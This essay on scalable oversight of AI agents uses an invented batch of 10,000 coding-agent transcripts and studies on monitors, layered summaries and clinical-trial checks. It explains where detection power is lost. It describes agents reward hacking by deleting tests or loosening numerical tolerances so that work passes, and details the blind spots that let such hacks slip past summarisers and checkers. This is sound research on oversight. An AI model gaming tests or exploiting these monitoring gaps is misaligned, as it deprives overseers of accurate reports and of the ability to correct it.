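# Scalable oversight when the overseer does not see the original

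## What it means to oversee something you do not examine

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the people responsible cannot fully check. For example, a software company may use AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, using tools to read files, run commands and react to the results. The company has this problem when its agents finish thousands of coding tasks overnight and its engineers have time to look at only a few dozen. The engineers approve or reject the work based on pass rates, summaries, risk scores and alerts, which another AI system may well have written.

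Researchers have used the term "scalable oversight" in two ways. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2016 definition, in which the task is to make effective use of limited human oversight. By 2022 the focus had moved from overseers' lack of time to their lack of ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) discusses supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what has to be evaluated.

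Bodkin and colleagues think the shortage of time bites first. In their view the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output is too hard for experts, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". (Selsam could presumably still read it.)

### Ten thousand transcripts

Suppose a team runs coding agents on 10,000 tasks and keeps a transcript of each run, the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did. In 100 of the runs, the agent reward hacked, meaning it earned a good score in a way the task's author did not intend, for instance by editing the tests until they passed. The team doesn't know how many runs involved reward hacking, or which ones. It can read 500 transcripts before it has to decide what to do with the work. These figures are invented to illustrate the terms that follow.

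Each transcript is an *original*, the thing the team is supposed to oversee. In other settings the original is a dataset, a source text, a code base or a model's internal computation. A *report* is anything made from the original that someone reads in its place, such as the dashboard line "bug fixed, all tests pass". The *overseer* is the person or model whose verdict counts, in this case the team lead who accepts or rejects the batch. *Direct inspection* means reading the original itself, as when an engineer reads transcript 4,212 from the first command to the last. A *checker* is an automated reader, usually a language model, that goes through originals or reports and flags problems. The team might use one to scan all 10,000 transcripts for edits to test files.

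Two numbers describe how good a check is. *Detection power* is the probability that the check flags a faulty item. A checker that flags 80 of the 100 hacked transcripts has a detection power of 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that the check flags a sound item. If the same checker flags 495 of the 9,900 honest transcripts, its false-alarm rate is 5%.

Although the checker seems decent, it has flagged 575 transcripts, more than the team can read, and about 86% of the flags are false. Honest transcripts outnumber hacked ones by 99 to one, so even a small error rate on the honest ones produces many false flags.

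The team could ignore the checker and read 500 transcripts chosen at random. On average, five of those would be hacked, and the chance of drawing at least one is above 99%. If the readers recognise reward hacking when they see it, they will almost certainly learn that it happens, but they will leave about 95 hacked runs unread.

Going back to the original can reveal problems that a score does not show. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which evaluates AI agents on standard benchmarks, reports an example involving TAU-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents. The researchers had finished running an agent from TAU-bench's official code before they discovered that the agent's prompt contained actual examples from the benchmark. They could not have learned this from its accuracy score. They found it through an automated analysis of the agents' logs and dropped the agent from their results.

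### How overseers get separated from originals

Volume alone can keep an overseer from examining most of the material. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of transcripts in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff for review. Many of these came from OpenAI's own people deliberately testing the system. Even counting those tests, fewer than one transcript in ten thousand set off such an alert.

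The arrangement has since grown more elaborate. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response: probes that read signals inside the model, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The person who responds is mostly reading reports, some of which are about other reports.

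Nobody in the field seems to recommend that overseers stop examining originals altogether. The guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) calls exploring raw transcripts essential, but says reading all of them is impractical for large datasets and suggests sampling.

Length is a separate obstacle. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent's run can take a handful of calls or thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents working in parallel. *Seven simple steps* suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or the five turns on either side of a moment of interest. This saves a lot of time, but it is no longer quite direct inspection. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* puts special weight on the agent's written reasoning because intent often appears there before it shows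 in any outward action, and someone who reads only parts of a transcript may well miss the sentence that reveals it.

Overseers may also lack the expertise to judge the work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision breaks down when an agent works outside its reviewer's field, a problem governments faced long before AI companies did. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how American public agencies took on work, such as setting railroad rates and assessing environmental risk, that soon exceeded what the public or its appointed overseers could judge. Oversight moved from substance to procedure. Courts came to rely on a record that a generalist could follow, and asked whether it showed that the agency had confronted the relevant material and explained its choices. This compromise is workable, but it has an obvious weakness because the agency compiles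 the record.

Sometimes the overseer could read the original but is not allowed to. In lawsuits over AI systems, one side typically has far better access than the other to the model, data, internal documents and logs of the system in use, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). Privacy can also limit access. A hospital that is not allowed to show patients' conversations to an outside reviewer can still send the reviewer a count of complaints. One response is to give a few trusted outsiders more access. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, staff from four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work in a secure on-site environment under rules about what they may publish and when. This brings them nearer to the originals, but everyone else still has to rely on their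 reports.

Some originals are impossible for any human to read and understand, even with complete access to them. A neural network's computation, for example, is arithmetic on an enormous array of numbers, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes verifying such internal workings as increasingly intractable.

### Not seeing the evidence, and not understanding it

An overseer may have an *access problem*, in which the decisive evidence never reaches them, or an *assessment problem*, in which they have the evidence but cannot tell what it means. The choice of remedy depends on which problem they have. Hiring more readers would help if there were too many documents or the documents were too long, but it would do nothing about a locked archive and little about a field in which all the readers are amateurs.

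In one of the 100 hacked transcripts, the agent was supposed to repair a numerical routine but instead loosened a test, which now accepts answers that are off by 1% where it used to require six correct digits. If the team lead reads only the summary, "all tests pass", the lead has an access problem, and numerical expertise won't help because the summary omits the edit. If the lead opens the transcript and finds the edit, there may still be an assessment problem. Loosening a tolerance is sometimes the right thing to do, and a lead who doesn't know how accurate the routine ought to be can't tell from rereading the line whether it was right here.

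Remedies for an access problem bring the evidence to the overseer, such as summaries that link to the passages they rest on, exact quotations, a sample of originals read in full, or a legal right to see the logs. An assessment problem requires help with judging, such as running the routine on cases with known answers, asking a specialist, or breaking the question into pieces small enough for the lead to decide. The wrong kind of remedy wastes money and, worse, may reassure people. For example, a company that answers every complaint about oversight by publishing more logs does little for readers who cannot interpret the existing ones.

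The distinction goes back at least to around 2016, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about "informed oversight" and "adequate oversight". *Informed oversight*, a short encyclopedia entry that points to both pieces, puts the problem in symbols. An agent A picks an action *y*, and an overseer B gives it a score, B(*y*). Training pushes A towards actions that score well, but B cares about the action's true value, U(*y*). The scheme works if B(*y*) is a good estimate of U(*y*) even given everything A knows. If A knows something relevant that B does not, some actions may have a high B(*y*) and a low U(*y*), and training will reward A for finding them.

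Christiano's early example was an overseer who wants an AI system to make original art but cannot tell original art from plagiarism. The overseer sees the entire artwork and may even judge art better than the agent does. But the agent copied an existing picture, and the overseer would have to know how the agent produced the artwork to discover that. This is an access problem even though the finished product is in full view, so looking at the output should not count as direct inspection. For a coding agent, too, the right original to read may be the transcript rather than the finished code.

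An obvious fix is to let B see A's thought processes as well as the action. The *Informed oversight* entry considers this and finds a catch: B would then have to understand something about how A thinks. In other words, the fix turns an access problem into an assessment problem. Christiano made the general point in a later essay, using an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. Oversight can fail because the agent observes things that its overseer does not, and it can fail in the same way when the overseer observes everything the agent does but understands less of it. (Someone who works out a defence for themselves at least knows why it ought to work. Someone who scores another's defence may not.)

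Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing an overseer who cannot see the material from one who is less capable. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had language models judge questions with two possible answers. On some tasks, the answer depended on an article that the judge could not see. On others, the judge had all the information the stronger models had, but was in most cases less capable. The researchers tested debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of the judge, on both kinds of task. Debate made judges more accurate than they were on their own when the article was withheld, but gave a small advantage or none when nothing was withheld.

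Kenton and colleagues also tried giving the judge the article itself, and debate did not beat that. So there is a strong case for starting with the original when the overseer can get it and has time to read it. Their comparison also suggests a simple test, in which the overseer judges a few dozen items whose correct verdicts are known, first from the reports and then from the originals. If the verdicts improve, lack of access was the problem, but if they don't, more access is unlikely to help.

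Anyone comparing results in this field needs to know whether an experiment's judge is less able than the debaters or is missing a document, because success rates from one setting do not carry over to the other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests a gap in ability. Its judges were either people without expertise in the subject or less capable models, and its debaters had no privileged access to the right answers.

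### Oversight on a budget

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the central problem in overseeing AI systems is a shortage of time. It proposes that these systems will take a great many actions, each of which people would eventually understand if they spent long enough on it, but that nobody will have the time. The essay grants that cases where an AI system does something too subtle for any human ever to see what was wrong also matter, but expects them to be less common. On this view, the purpose of scalable oversight is to get better verdicts for each hour of human work.

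Which faults a project can catch depends on how much it spends investigating each action. If it spent its whole budget on one action, only an extraordinarily subtle fault would survive, and there would be no practical difference between such a fault being too expensive to find and being impossible to find. But a project has many actions to oversee, so it will spend much less on each. The essay applies this to early, very powerful models that are not much smarter than people. A dangerous action by such a model could plausibly escape twenty minutes of review, but it is hard to believe that it would escape an investigation that used the entire budget.

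In the example of the 10,000 transcripts, suppose a careful reading takes half an hour. The team's 500 readings then take 250 hours, and reading everything would take 5,000, roughly two and a half years of one person's work. Spread evenly over all 10,000 transcripts, the 250 hours come to 90 seconds each. That may be enough time to spot a deleted test file, but probably not to work out whether a loosened tolerance was justified. The same reader might settle that question in a day, so part of what looked like an assessment problem was a shortage of time.

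Lack of time only partly explains why overseers do not examine the original. More hours would not give an overseer access to a confidential log, and they would not give a layperson a specialist's judgement unless the layperson had years to learn. The explanation fits overseers who could in principle examine the original themselves, which probably describes most engineering teams today but fits a court or a member of the public much less well.

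In the discussion under the essay, a reader raised a different worry, asking what it would mean to understand one action, such as a left turn in a maze, apart from the plan it belongs to. The reply used the example of a code change that an AI system submits for review. The reviewer doesn't need to know the best possible solution, only how good the submitted one is and whether it does harm. But judging that may still require the surrounding code base, the tests, the purpose of the change and the full transcript. The time allowed for each item has to cover all of this reading, so half an hour per transcript may be too little.

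If oversight is a matter of degree, we can try to measure it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a contest between the overseer and the system being overseen. Each side gets an Elo score, as in chess, and the difference between the two scores corresponds to a probability of winning. A player's score for an oversight task rises with general ability, except at the low end, where the player is too weak to do the task at all, and at the high end, where more ability adds nothing. Engels fitted such curves to four games, including one about hidden flaws in code. For the 10,000 transcripts, the corresponding measure is detection power, which also depends on who is checking, what kind of fault they are looking for and how long they have.

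*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* distinguishes two ways time can run short, throughput and latency. Throughput is how many verdicts of a given quality the budget allows. Latency is how long each verdict takes, and it matters when an agent has to wait for permission or when the harm is done by the time anyone looks. The OpenAI monitor that IT Brief Australia described examined actions after they happened, and faster checking could eventually allow it to intervene beforehand. The team with the 10,000 transcripts is short of throughput. Latency is not a problem for it, because its agents have already finished and the work can wait until the 500 readings are done.

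## Working out where detection power is lost

An overseer who relies on reports can miss a fault because the report contains no sign of it, because the checker fails to recognise the sign, or because a person receives the flag and does nothing about it. Each failure needs a different repair, so a team that knows only that its checks catch about 60% of faults doesn't know what to fix.

### From 100 hacked runs to 61

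Suppose the team with 10,000 transcripts changes its arrangements. One model now writes a summary of each transcript, a checker reads the summaries instead of the transcripts, and engineers look into whatever the checker flags. Three things then have to go right, one after another, for the team to catch a hacked run. Some trace of the hack has to survive into the summary, the checker has to recognise it, and an engineer has to act on the flag by rejecting the run. The detection power of the whole arrangement is

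P(caught) = P(trace survives) × P(flagged, given that the trace survives) × P(acted on, given the flag)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 (invented, like the other figures about this team). Of the 100 hacked runs, 80 leave a trace in their summaries, the checker flags 68 of those, and the engineers reject 61. The other 39 get through, even though each probability is fairly high.

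The 0.9 is reasonable even if the engineers reject every hacked run they read, because they don't have time to read every flagged transcript. At the 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, the checker flags about 495 honest runs along with the 68 hacked ones, and the team can read only 500 transcripts. If the engineers pick from the queue at random, they read about 89% of the flagged hacked runs, and any errors of judgement would lower the share they reject.

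A more sensitive checker can therefore make things worse. Suppose the team adjusts the checker until it flags 95% of the hacks it could recognise, and this raises the false-alarm rate to 10%. It now flags 76 hacked runs and 990 honest ones. The team still reads 500, less than half the queue, so it catches about 36 hacked runs instead of about 60.

With the original numbers, perfect summaries would raise the total to about 77, a perfect checker would raise it to 72, and engineers who acted on every true flag would raise it to 68. So the summaries deserve attention first. To get such numbers for a real system, the team has to follow runs it already knows are hacked through each stage and record where each one drops out.

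### The same average with a hole in it

The 0.8 for the summaries could describe a summariser that drops a fifth of all hacks more or less at random, or one that reliably reports most kinds of hack but never reports one kind. In the second case, suppose 80 of the hacked runs deleted or rewrote tests, and 20 loosened a numerical tolerance. The summariser always mentions changes to whole tests but never changes to single numbers.

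| | Tests deleted or rewritten | Tolerance loosened | All hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Trace survives in the summary | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Checker flags the run | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| Engineers reject the run | 61 | 0 | 61 |

The overall figure is still 61%, but detection power is about 77% for one type of hack and zero for the other. (Strictly, the checker's false alarms will pick out about one of the 20 by luck. It would flag an honest run just as often, so the flag tells the team nothing about tolerances.)

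The difference matters most when a fault recurs. If misses are random and an agent hacks five runs, the team has about a 99% chance of catching at least one. If the agent loosens tolerances, the team can expect to miss every one, whether there are five or fifty. Buying a better checker or training the engineers doesn't help, because the evidence reaches neither the checker nor the engineers.

An average also goes out of date when the mix of faults changes. If half of next month's hacks are loosened tolerances, overall detection power falls to 38% even though the system hasn't changed. If the team trains its agents on these verdicts, it penalises deleted tests but lets loosened tolerances pass, so the agents may well learn to loosen tolerances instead of deleting tests.

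### When losses multiply and when they overlap

The formula above is exact because each probability is conditional on the stage before it. But people tend to measure each stage separately and multiply the results, which assumes that the stages miss faults independently of each other.

That assumption can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the team tests each stage on the same 100 faults, always with good input, and the summariser, checker and engineers handle 80, 85 and 90 of them correctly. If the summariser's 20 misses include every fault that the checker or the engineers miss, the whole chain catches 80. If no two stages miss the same fault, the losses add up to 45 and the chain catches 55. If the misses are independent, the chain catches about 61, the product of the three rates.

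The more stages a chain has, the more its overall accuracy depends on how their errors overlap. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a ten-stage pipeline in which language models do most of the work of a systematic review, a study that collects and combines all the research on a medical question. Lin and Yeh calculate that if every stage is 95% accurate and errors are independent, the whole pipeline is only 60% accurate. If the errors are not independent, its accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

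Lin and Yeh think the 60% substantially overstates the problem, for three reasons. People step in at several points and correct errors. Many errors don't cause further ones, since a study that the pipeline wrongly excludes is just missing from later stages. And the statistical stages run in the statistical software R, which adds no language-model errors. These are arguments rather than measurements, because Lin and Yeh had not yet validated the pipeline.

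The point about R applies well to oversight. Replacing a model with a script that lists every changed line in the test files removes one source of loss, because the script will lose very little. The point about absent studies applies poorly, because leaving one study out of thirty may hardly change a pooled result, whereas an overseer looking for a fault fails if the report omits it.

Whether people correct errors depends on which cases reach them. In meta-pipe, a model screens each title and abstract twice, and people resolve the disagreements. If the model rejects a relevant study both times, there is no disagreement, so this step gives nobody a reason to look at the study. (Lin and Yeh state that two passes by the same model measure its stability and don't replace independent reviewers.) Likewise, if the engineers in the example read only flagged transcripts, they can correct false alarms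 but not misses.

### Why the best test on a report cannot beat the best test on the original

In one sense, even a very good report can't make faults easier to detect than the original does. For any given false-alarm rate, the best possible test on the original is at least as good as the best possible test on the report. This is because anyone who holds the original can produce a report in the same way and apply the best report-only test to it, with the same detection power and false-alarm rate. They can also try tests that use the rest of the original.

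Information theorists call the general result the data processing inequality. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, explains it in terms of prediction: if you use Y to predict X, processing Y can only reduce your predictive power. Write F for whether there is a fault, O for the original and R for the report. Then

I(F; R) ≤ I(F; O)

where I(F; R), the mutual information, measures how much knowing the report reduces uncertainty about the fault.

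The inequality holds only if the original is the report's only source of relevant information. A summariser that also runs the code, or compares the transcript with the other 9,999, adds evidence, so its report may contain more information than that transcript alone.

A more serious limit is that "the best possible test" assumes a reader with unlimited time and skill. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that counts only the information an observer with given abilities can use. Unlike mutual information, this measure can increase when the data is processed. For example, re-sorting a long log by file name adds no information, but it may help a hurried reader notice that the agent edited one test file eleven times.

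So a good report may well be better than the raw transcript for a reader with little time. Imagine that an engineer finds 30% of hacks by skimming the transcript for 90 seconds and 95% by reading it carefully for half an hour, while the chain of summary, checker and engineer finds 61%. The summary contains less than the transcript, but it can help reviewers find faults when they have only 90 seconds. An engineer who skims the transcript still has a small chance of noticing a loosened tolerance that the summary never mentions. Xu and colleagues' theory allows for a summary to be more useful than the transcript in some cases, but a team would have to measure which cases those are for its own readers.

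### Clinical trials with and without the patients' data

One large comparison between reading reports and reading something closer to the originals comes from medicine. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, where he was an editor. He had a spreadsheet of each patient's data for 153 trials, and only the manuscript and its summary statistics for the other 373. He found false data in 67 of the 153 (44%) and in 6 of the 373 (2%). "False" here includes duplicated data, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

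A summary could lose the evidence. According to Carlisle, papers typically report five baseline variables, such as age and weight, as ten means with their standard deviations. The median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. If someone duplicates the data on 50 patients to make 100, every mean stays the same and the standard deviations barely change. No test on those means will reveal the copying, but sorting the spreadsheet might.

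Still, detection power can't be calculated from the 44% and 2%, because nobody knows how many trials in each group really had false data. The groups also differed in how their trials were selected. Until March 2019, Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that had aroused suspicion, 16 out of 314. After that, the journal routinely asked for them from authors in the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts. In an editorial published with the study, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, Ioannidis (2020) calls the 153 trials "a biased, select sample".

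Selection probably explains some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. After March 2019, according to Carlisle's counts for each country, he found false data in 60 of 137 trials with spreadsheets and 2 of 75 without. If spreadsheets made no difference to detection, false data would have to be about 16 times as common in the trials with spreadsheets. The seven countries don't account for the contrast either. In trials from other countries over the same period, he found false data in 12 of 29 with spreadsheets and none of the 57 without, although he considered only one of the 12 fatally flawed.

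Carlisle also calculated from each paper's summary statistics whether the treatment groups were suspiciously similar or different at the start. Of the 73 trials in which he found false data, 61 had a p-value above 0.01 on this test, so the test alone would have picked out only about 16% of them at that threshold. Even that figure may be too high, because low p-values prompted most of the early requests for spreadsheets, which made him more likely to find false data in trials with low p-values.

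Carlisle judged one trial first from the paper and then from its spreadsheet. He edited the paper through five revisions, and the journal published it in March 2019 and requested the spreadsheet that same month. When he sorted the 536 rows by age, height and weight, he could see that someone had copied whole segments.

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, went back to the trials from the later period. They counted 35 with problems bad enough to justify retraction, and the journal had patient-level data for every one. These trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but Bramley and colleagues found no reliable way to pick them out without the patient data. (Their work relies on the journal's original investigations, so it doesn't independently confirm Carlisle's judgements.)

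Having the spreadsheet did not guarantee detection. In one trial, Carlisle overlooked repeated sequences of numbers until the paper's fourth revision, after which the authors explained that a medical student had made up the data. Ioannidis suspects that Carlisle caught mostly careless fabricators and missed more skilful ones. He also notes that Carlisle's study did not measure whether a second assessor would have agreed. The work was slow, averaging about three hours per trial.

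### Full checks that corrected very little

Other evidence from clinical trials seems to point the other way. In source data verification, a monitor compares the forms a hospital submits to a trial with the patients' medical records. Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, analysed 1,168 trials and found that this checking led to corrections in a median of 1.1% of the data, while all data-cleaning methods together corrected 3.7%. They concluded that source data verification has a negligible effect on data quality, though most of them worked for drug companies, which pay for the checks.

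Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, compared one trial's results before and after monitors had checked the important data for all 533 patients. The main result, on survival, barely changed, but the odds ratio for tumour response, which favoured the new treatment, fell from 2.45 to 1.67, mostly because the two datasets contained different scans. The monitors also missed four ineligible patients whom the trial team had already identified.

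We can't work out a check's detection power from a low correction rate alone. Monitors would correct 1.1% of the data if 1.1% were wrong and they found every error, but also if 5.5% were wrong and they found a fifth of the errors. In *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) looked for studies that had measured the accuracy of these checks against the truth, and found none.

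These numbers don't conflict with Carlisle's findings, partly because the two count different things. If someone invents 50 of the 4,559 cells in a spreadsheet, 1.1% of the data are false, but Carlisle would count the whole trial as one with false data. Fifty invented results that favour the new drug could also decide the outcome, while fifty typing errors scattered evenly across the treatment groups would probably do little harm.

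The two checks also detect different faults. Source data verification compares the form with the medical record, so it will pass an invented value if someone has written the same value in both. Carlisle could rarely tell whether an individual value was true, but he looked for patterns across many values, which a monitor comparing one cell at a time is unlikely to notice. Direct inspection can also miss faults, depending on what the inspector does with the original.

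In a stroke-prevention trial from the early 1990s, with 7,040 patients at 60 centres, one centre had enrolled 438 patients, most of whom never received the treatments. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, a review of ways to monitor trials, reports that the trial used source data verification at all its sites. Yet Tudur Smith and colleagues cite the trial as a case in which on-site monitoring missed fabricated data that central checks then detected.

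de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, reanalysed the trial's data without telling the analyst which centre was fraudulent. Their software compared every centre with the others on 838 statistical tests and flagged five, with the fraudulent one in second place. Blood pressure at that centre varied too little between patients, and staff had reported no minor side effects at all. The software would have flagged the centre after a quarter of its data had come in, about a year before the trial's own detailed investigation. The top-ranked centre turned out to have older and sicker patients, so that flag was a false alarm as far as fraud was concerned. Most of the researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of monitoring.

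Source data verification may be more useful for finding omissions. Sheetz and colleagues found that hospitals entered 7.5% of adverse events within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8% within a week, although they would have reported some of these anyway. Nobody expects any particular patient to have an adverse event, so a missing one leaves no obvious gap in the form, and the monitor has to read the medical record to notice it. Similarly, an engineer who only checks each statement in a summary against the transcript will confirm that all tests pass, and may never ask about the tolerance.

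## Building summaries that lead back to the original

The team's chain of summary, checker and engineer misses more hacked runs at the summary stage than at either of the others. Citing the passages behind each claim won't reveal a fault that the summary omits, but it lets an engineer go straight to the relevant lines of a flagged run instead of reading for half an hour, and it makes mistakes in the summary easier to find.

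### Summaries of summaries

Summarising in layers goes back to *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although the model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Software cut each book into about 200 pieces, and the model summarised each piece. It then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until a single summary remained. The people whose ratings trained the model did not have to read whole books, which takes more than 12 hours each. Handling one summary took less than a fiftieth of that time.

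Anyone who doubts a fact in the final summary can also look for it in the summaries one level down, then in the level below that, and eventually in the book itself.

Errors can also pass from lower-level summaries to higher-level ones. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand in a dance, but the model, which lacked the context of the rest of the chapter, reported a marriage proposal. Raters compared each summary only with the text the model had received, so at the next level up, a summary that repeated the proposal would have counted as accurate. Whole-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. They suggest that letting raters consult the book might have helped, but it would have complicated their software and the raters' task.

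Some losses were omissions, such as a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also describe a subtler case, in which a novel builds up love or resentment through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. The theme then disappears even though no single summary is bad.

### How Anthropic monitored computer use

In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons on websites. The company expected spam and fraud, but it also wanted to catch misuse it had not thought of. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Anthropic built, which adapts the layered method to monitoring and runs alongside ordinary classifiers.

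A model first writes an *interaction summary* of each prompt and Claude's response. The original can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and include images. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and follows a fixed structure covering what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used.

A model can read hundreds of interaction summaries at once. It usually takes all those from one user and writes a *usage summary*, which breaks down what the user has been doing, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The prompt defines several tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns a tier. The tier determines what people review. A reviewer reads the usage summary and, if it suggests a violation, opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic may then warn or ban the user.

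Suppose two customers each ask Claude 300 times to click a button. One is testing a website, and the other runs a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A classifier that scores one request at a time gives every request a low score, so adding up or averaging the scores won't tell the customers apart. The second layer, a usage summary, can distinguish them because it shows that one customer's clicks were on their own checkout page and the other's were on other companies' adverts.

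This works only if the interaction summaries record which button Claude clicked. The model writes each one without seeing the other 299, and a single click on an advert may not seem worth describing. If an interaction summary leaves out the web address, the usage summary can't recover it, just as a summary of a novel can't recover a theme that the chapter summaries left out.

It therefore helps to decide in advance what every summary must record. Wu and colleagues tried something similar on 100 questions about books and films. When they put the question into the prompt at every level, 29 of the final summaries contained a correct answer, compared with 10 when the model summarised without the question. But they had to run the whole tree again for each question. The team with the coding agents could require every summary to list all changes to tests and numerical thresholds, which might well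 keep the loosened tolerances in the summaries. This requirement would not help with a type of hack that nobody had thought to list.

### What 96% and 98% leave open

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared interaction summaries with the originals, using real traffic and attempts by the company's own testers to misuse the feature. They rated each summary on a four-point scale for accuracy (containing nothing invented) and for completeness. The top two grades counted as sufficient, and 96% of the summaries reached them for accuracy and 98% for completeness. Sumers and colleagues call the sample diversified, but don't give its size or separate figures for harmful interactions.

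Without separate figures for rare harmful cases, we can't tell how well the summaries handle them. If 98% of the team's 10,000 summaries were complete, 200 would be incomplete. Only 100 runs were hacked, so those 200 could include all of the hacked runs or none. A *blind spot*, a type of fault that the checks almost never catch, may barely affect the score. For example, a summariser that left out all 20 loosened tolerances could still score 99.8%.

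The second-best grade also allows minor deficiencies, and a rater may well count one changed number as minor.

The reviewers of usage summaries opened the underlying interactions only when a summary looked suspicious. Sumers and colleagues found the summaries highly reliable in practice, which is good evidence that a suspicious summary usually deserves attention. But nobody opened the interactions of users whose summaries looked innocent, so the finding is not evidence about those users.

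They also compared the automatic harm tiers with the reviewers' judgements, using precision (the share of flagged users who were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful users whom the system flagged). Recall is another name for detection power, but here it covers only harm that a reviewer could see in a summary. Suppose 50 users are misusing the feature, 40 of their summaries show it, and the model puts 36 of those in a harmful tier. The model and the reviewers both count the ten users whose summaries don't show the misuse as harmless, so measured recall is 36 out of 40, or 90%. The system has actually caught 36 out of 50, or 72%.

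The random sample can show that the cited interactions were unrepresentative, or that a user who sends spam is also doing something worse. But to find users the system missed altogether, someone has to open originals whose summaries look fine. Sumers and colleagues note that reviewing unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and that there is too much of it to review. Privacy is probably less of a concern for a company that oversees its own coding agents, and even a modest sample would be informative.

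### Clio and what followed

Two months earlier, Anthropic had published *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes a related tool that looks for patterns across many users, while hierarchical summarization usually examines one user in depth. Clio summarises each conversation, groups conversations with similar summaries into clusters, titles each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff can browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

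In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. A system that summarised each account separately might have missed the coordination, because the evidence was the similarity between accounts.

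Clio's validation reports accuracy separately for ordinary and worrying conversations, which is more informative than a single average. Raters read 200 conversations alongside their summaries and judged 93% of the summaries accurate for randomly chosen conversations and 98% for conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The flagged half contains only the kinds of harm that existing tools can detect, so the 98% may not apply to harm that they miss.

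Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. The model typically kept the more harmful requests. That is the right bias for a safety tool, but it depends on the model correctly identifying which requests are harmful.

Tamkin and colleagues also used a random sample of conversations, rather than suspicious cases, to look for harm that the safety classifiers had missed. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and they compared the average rating in each cluster with how often the classifiers had flagged its conversations. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in one cluster of unconstrained role-play. The comparison assumes Claude's ratings are correct, which is reasonable as a first pass because they correlated at 0.84 with human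 ratings of the same 200 conversations. But it can't reveal harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss.

Clio is a poor tool for finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues say it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and won't help find a single case of extreme misuse. In ordinary use, the privacy rules make this worse by removing small clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such systems might leak private information, gives clusters of fewer than 50 chats as an example. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it keeps small clusters but restricts who can see the results.

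Yan, Yu and colleagues later tested whether conclusions drawn from layered summaries hold up (*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained a language model to play the board game Diplomacy. They summarised each game, then each batch of games, and used another model to generate hypotheses about how the first model's behaviour had changed during training. Three developers who had worked on the training setup rated the 14 hypotheses, and on average found 90% of them worth exploring.

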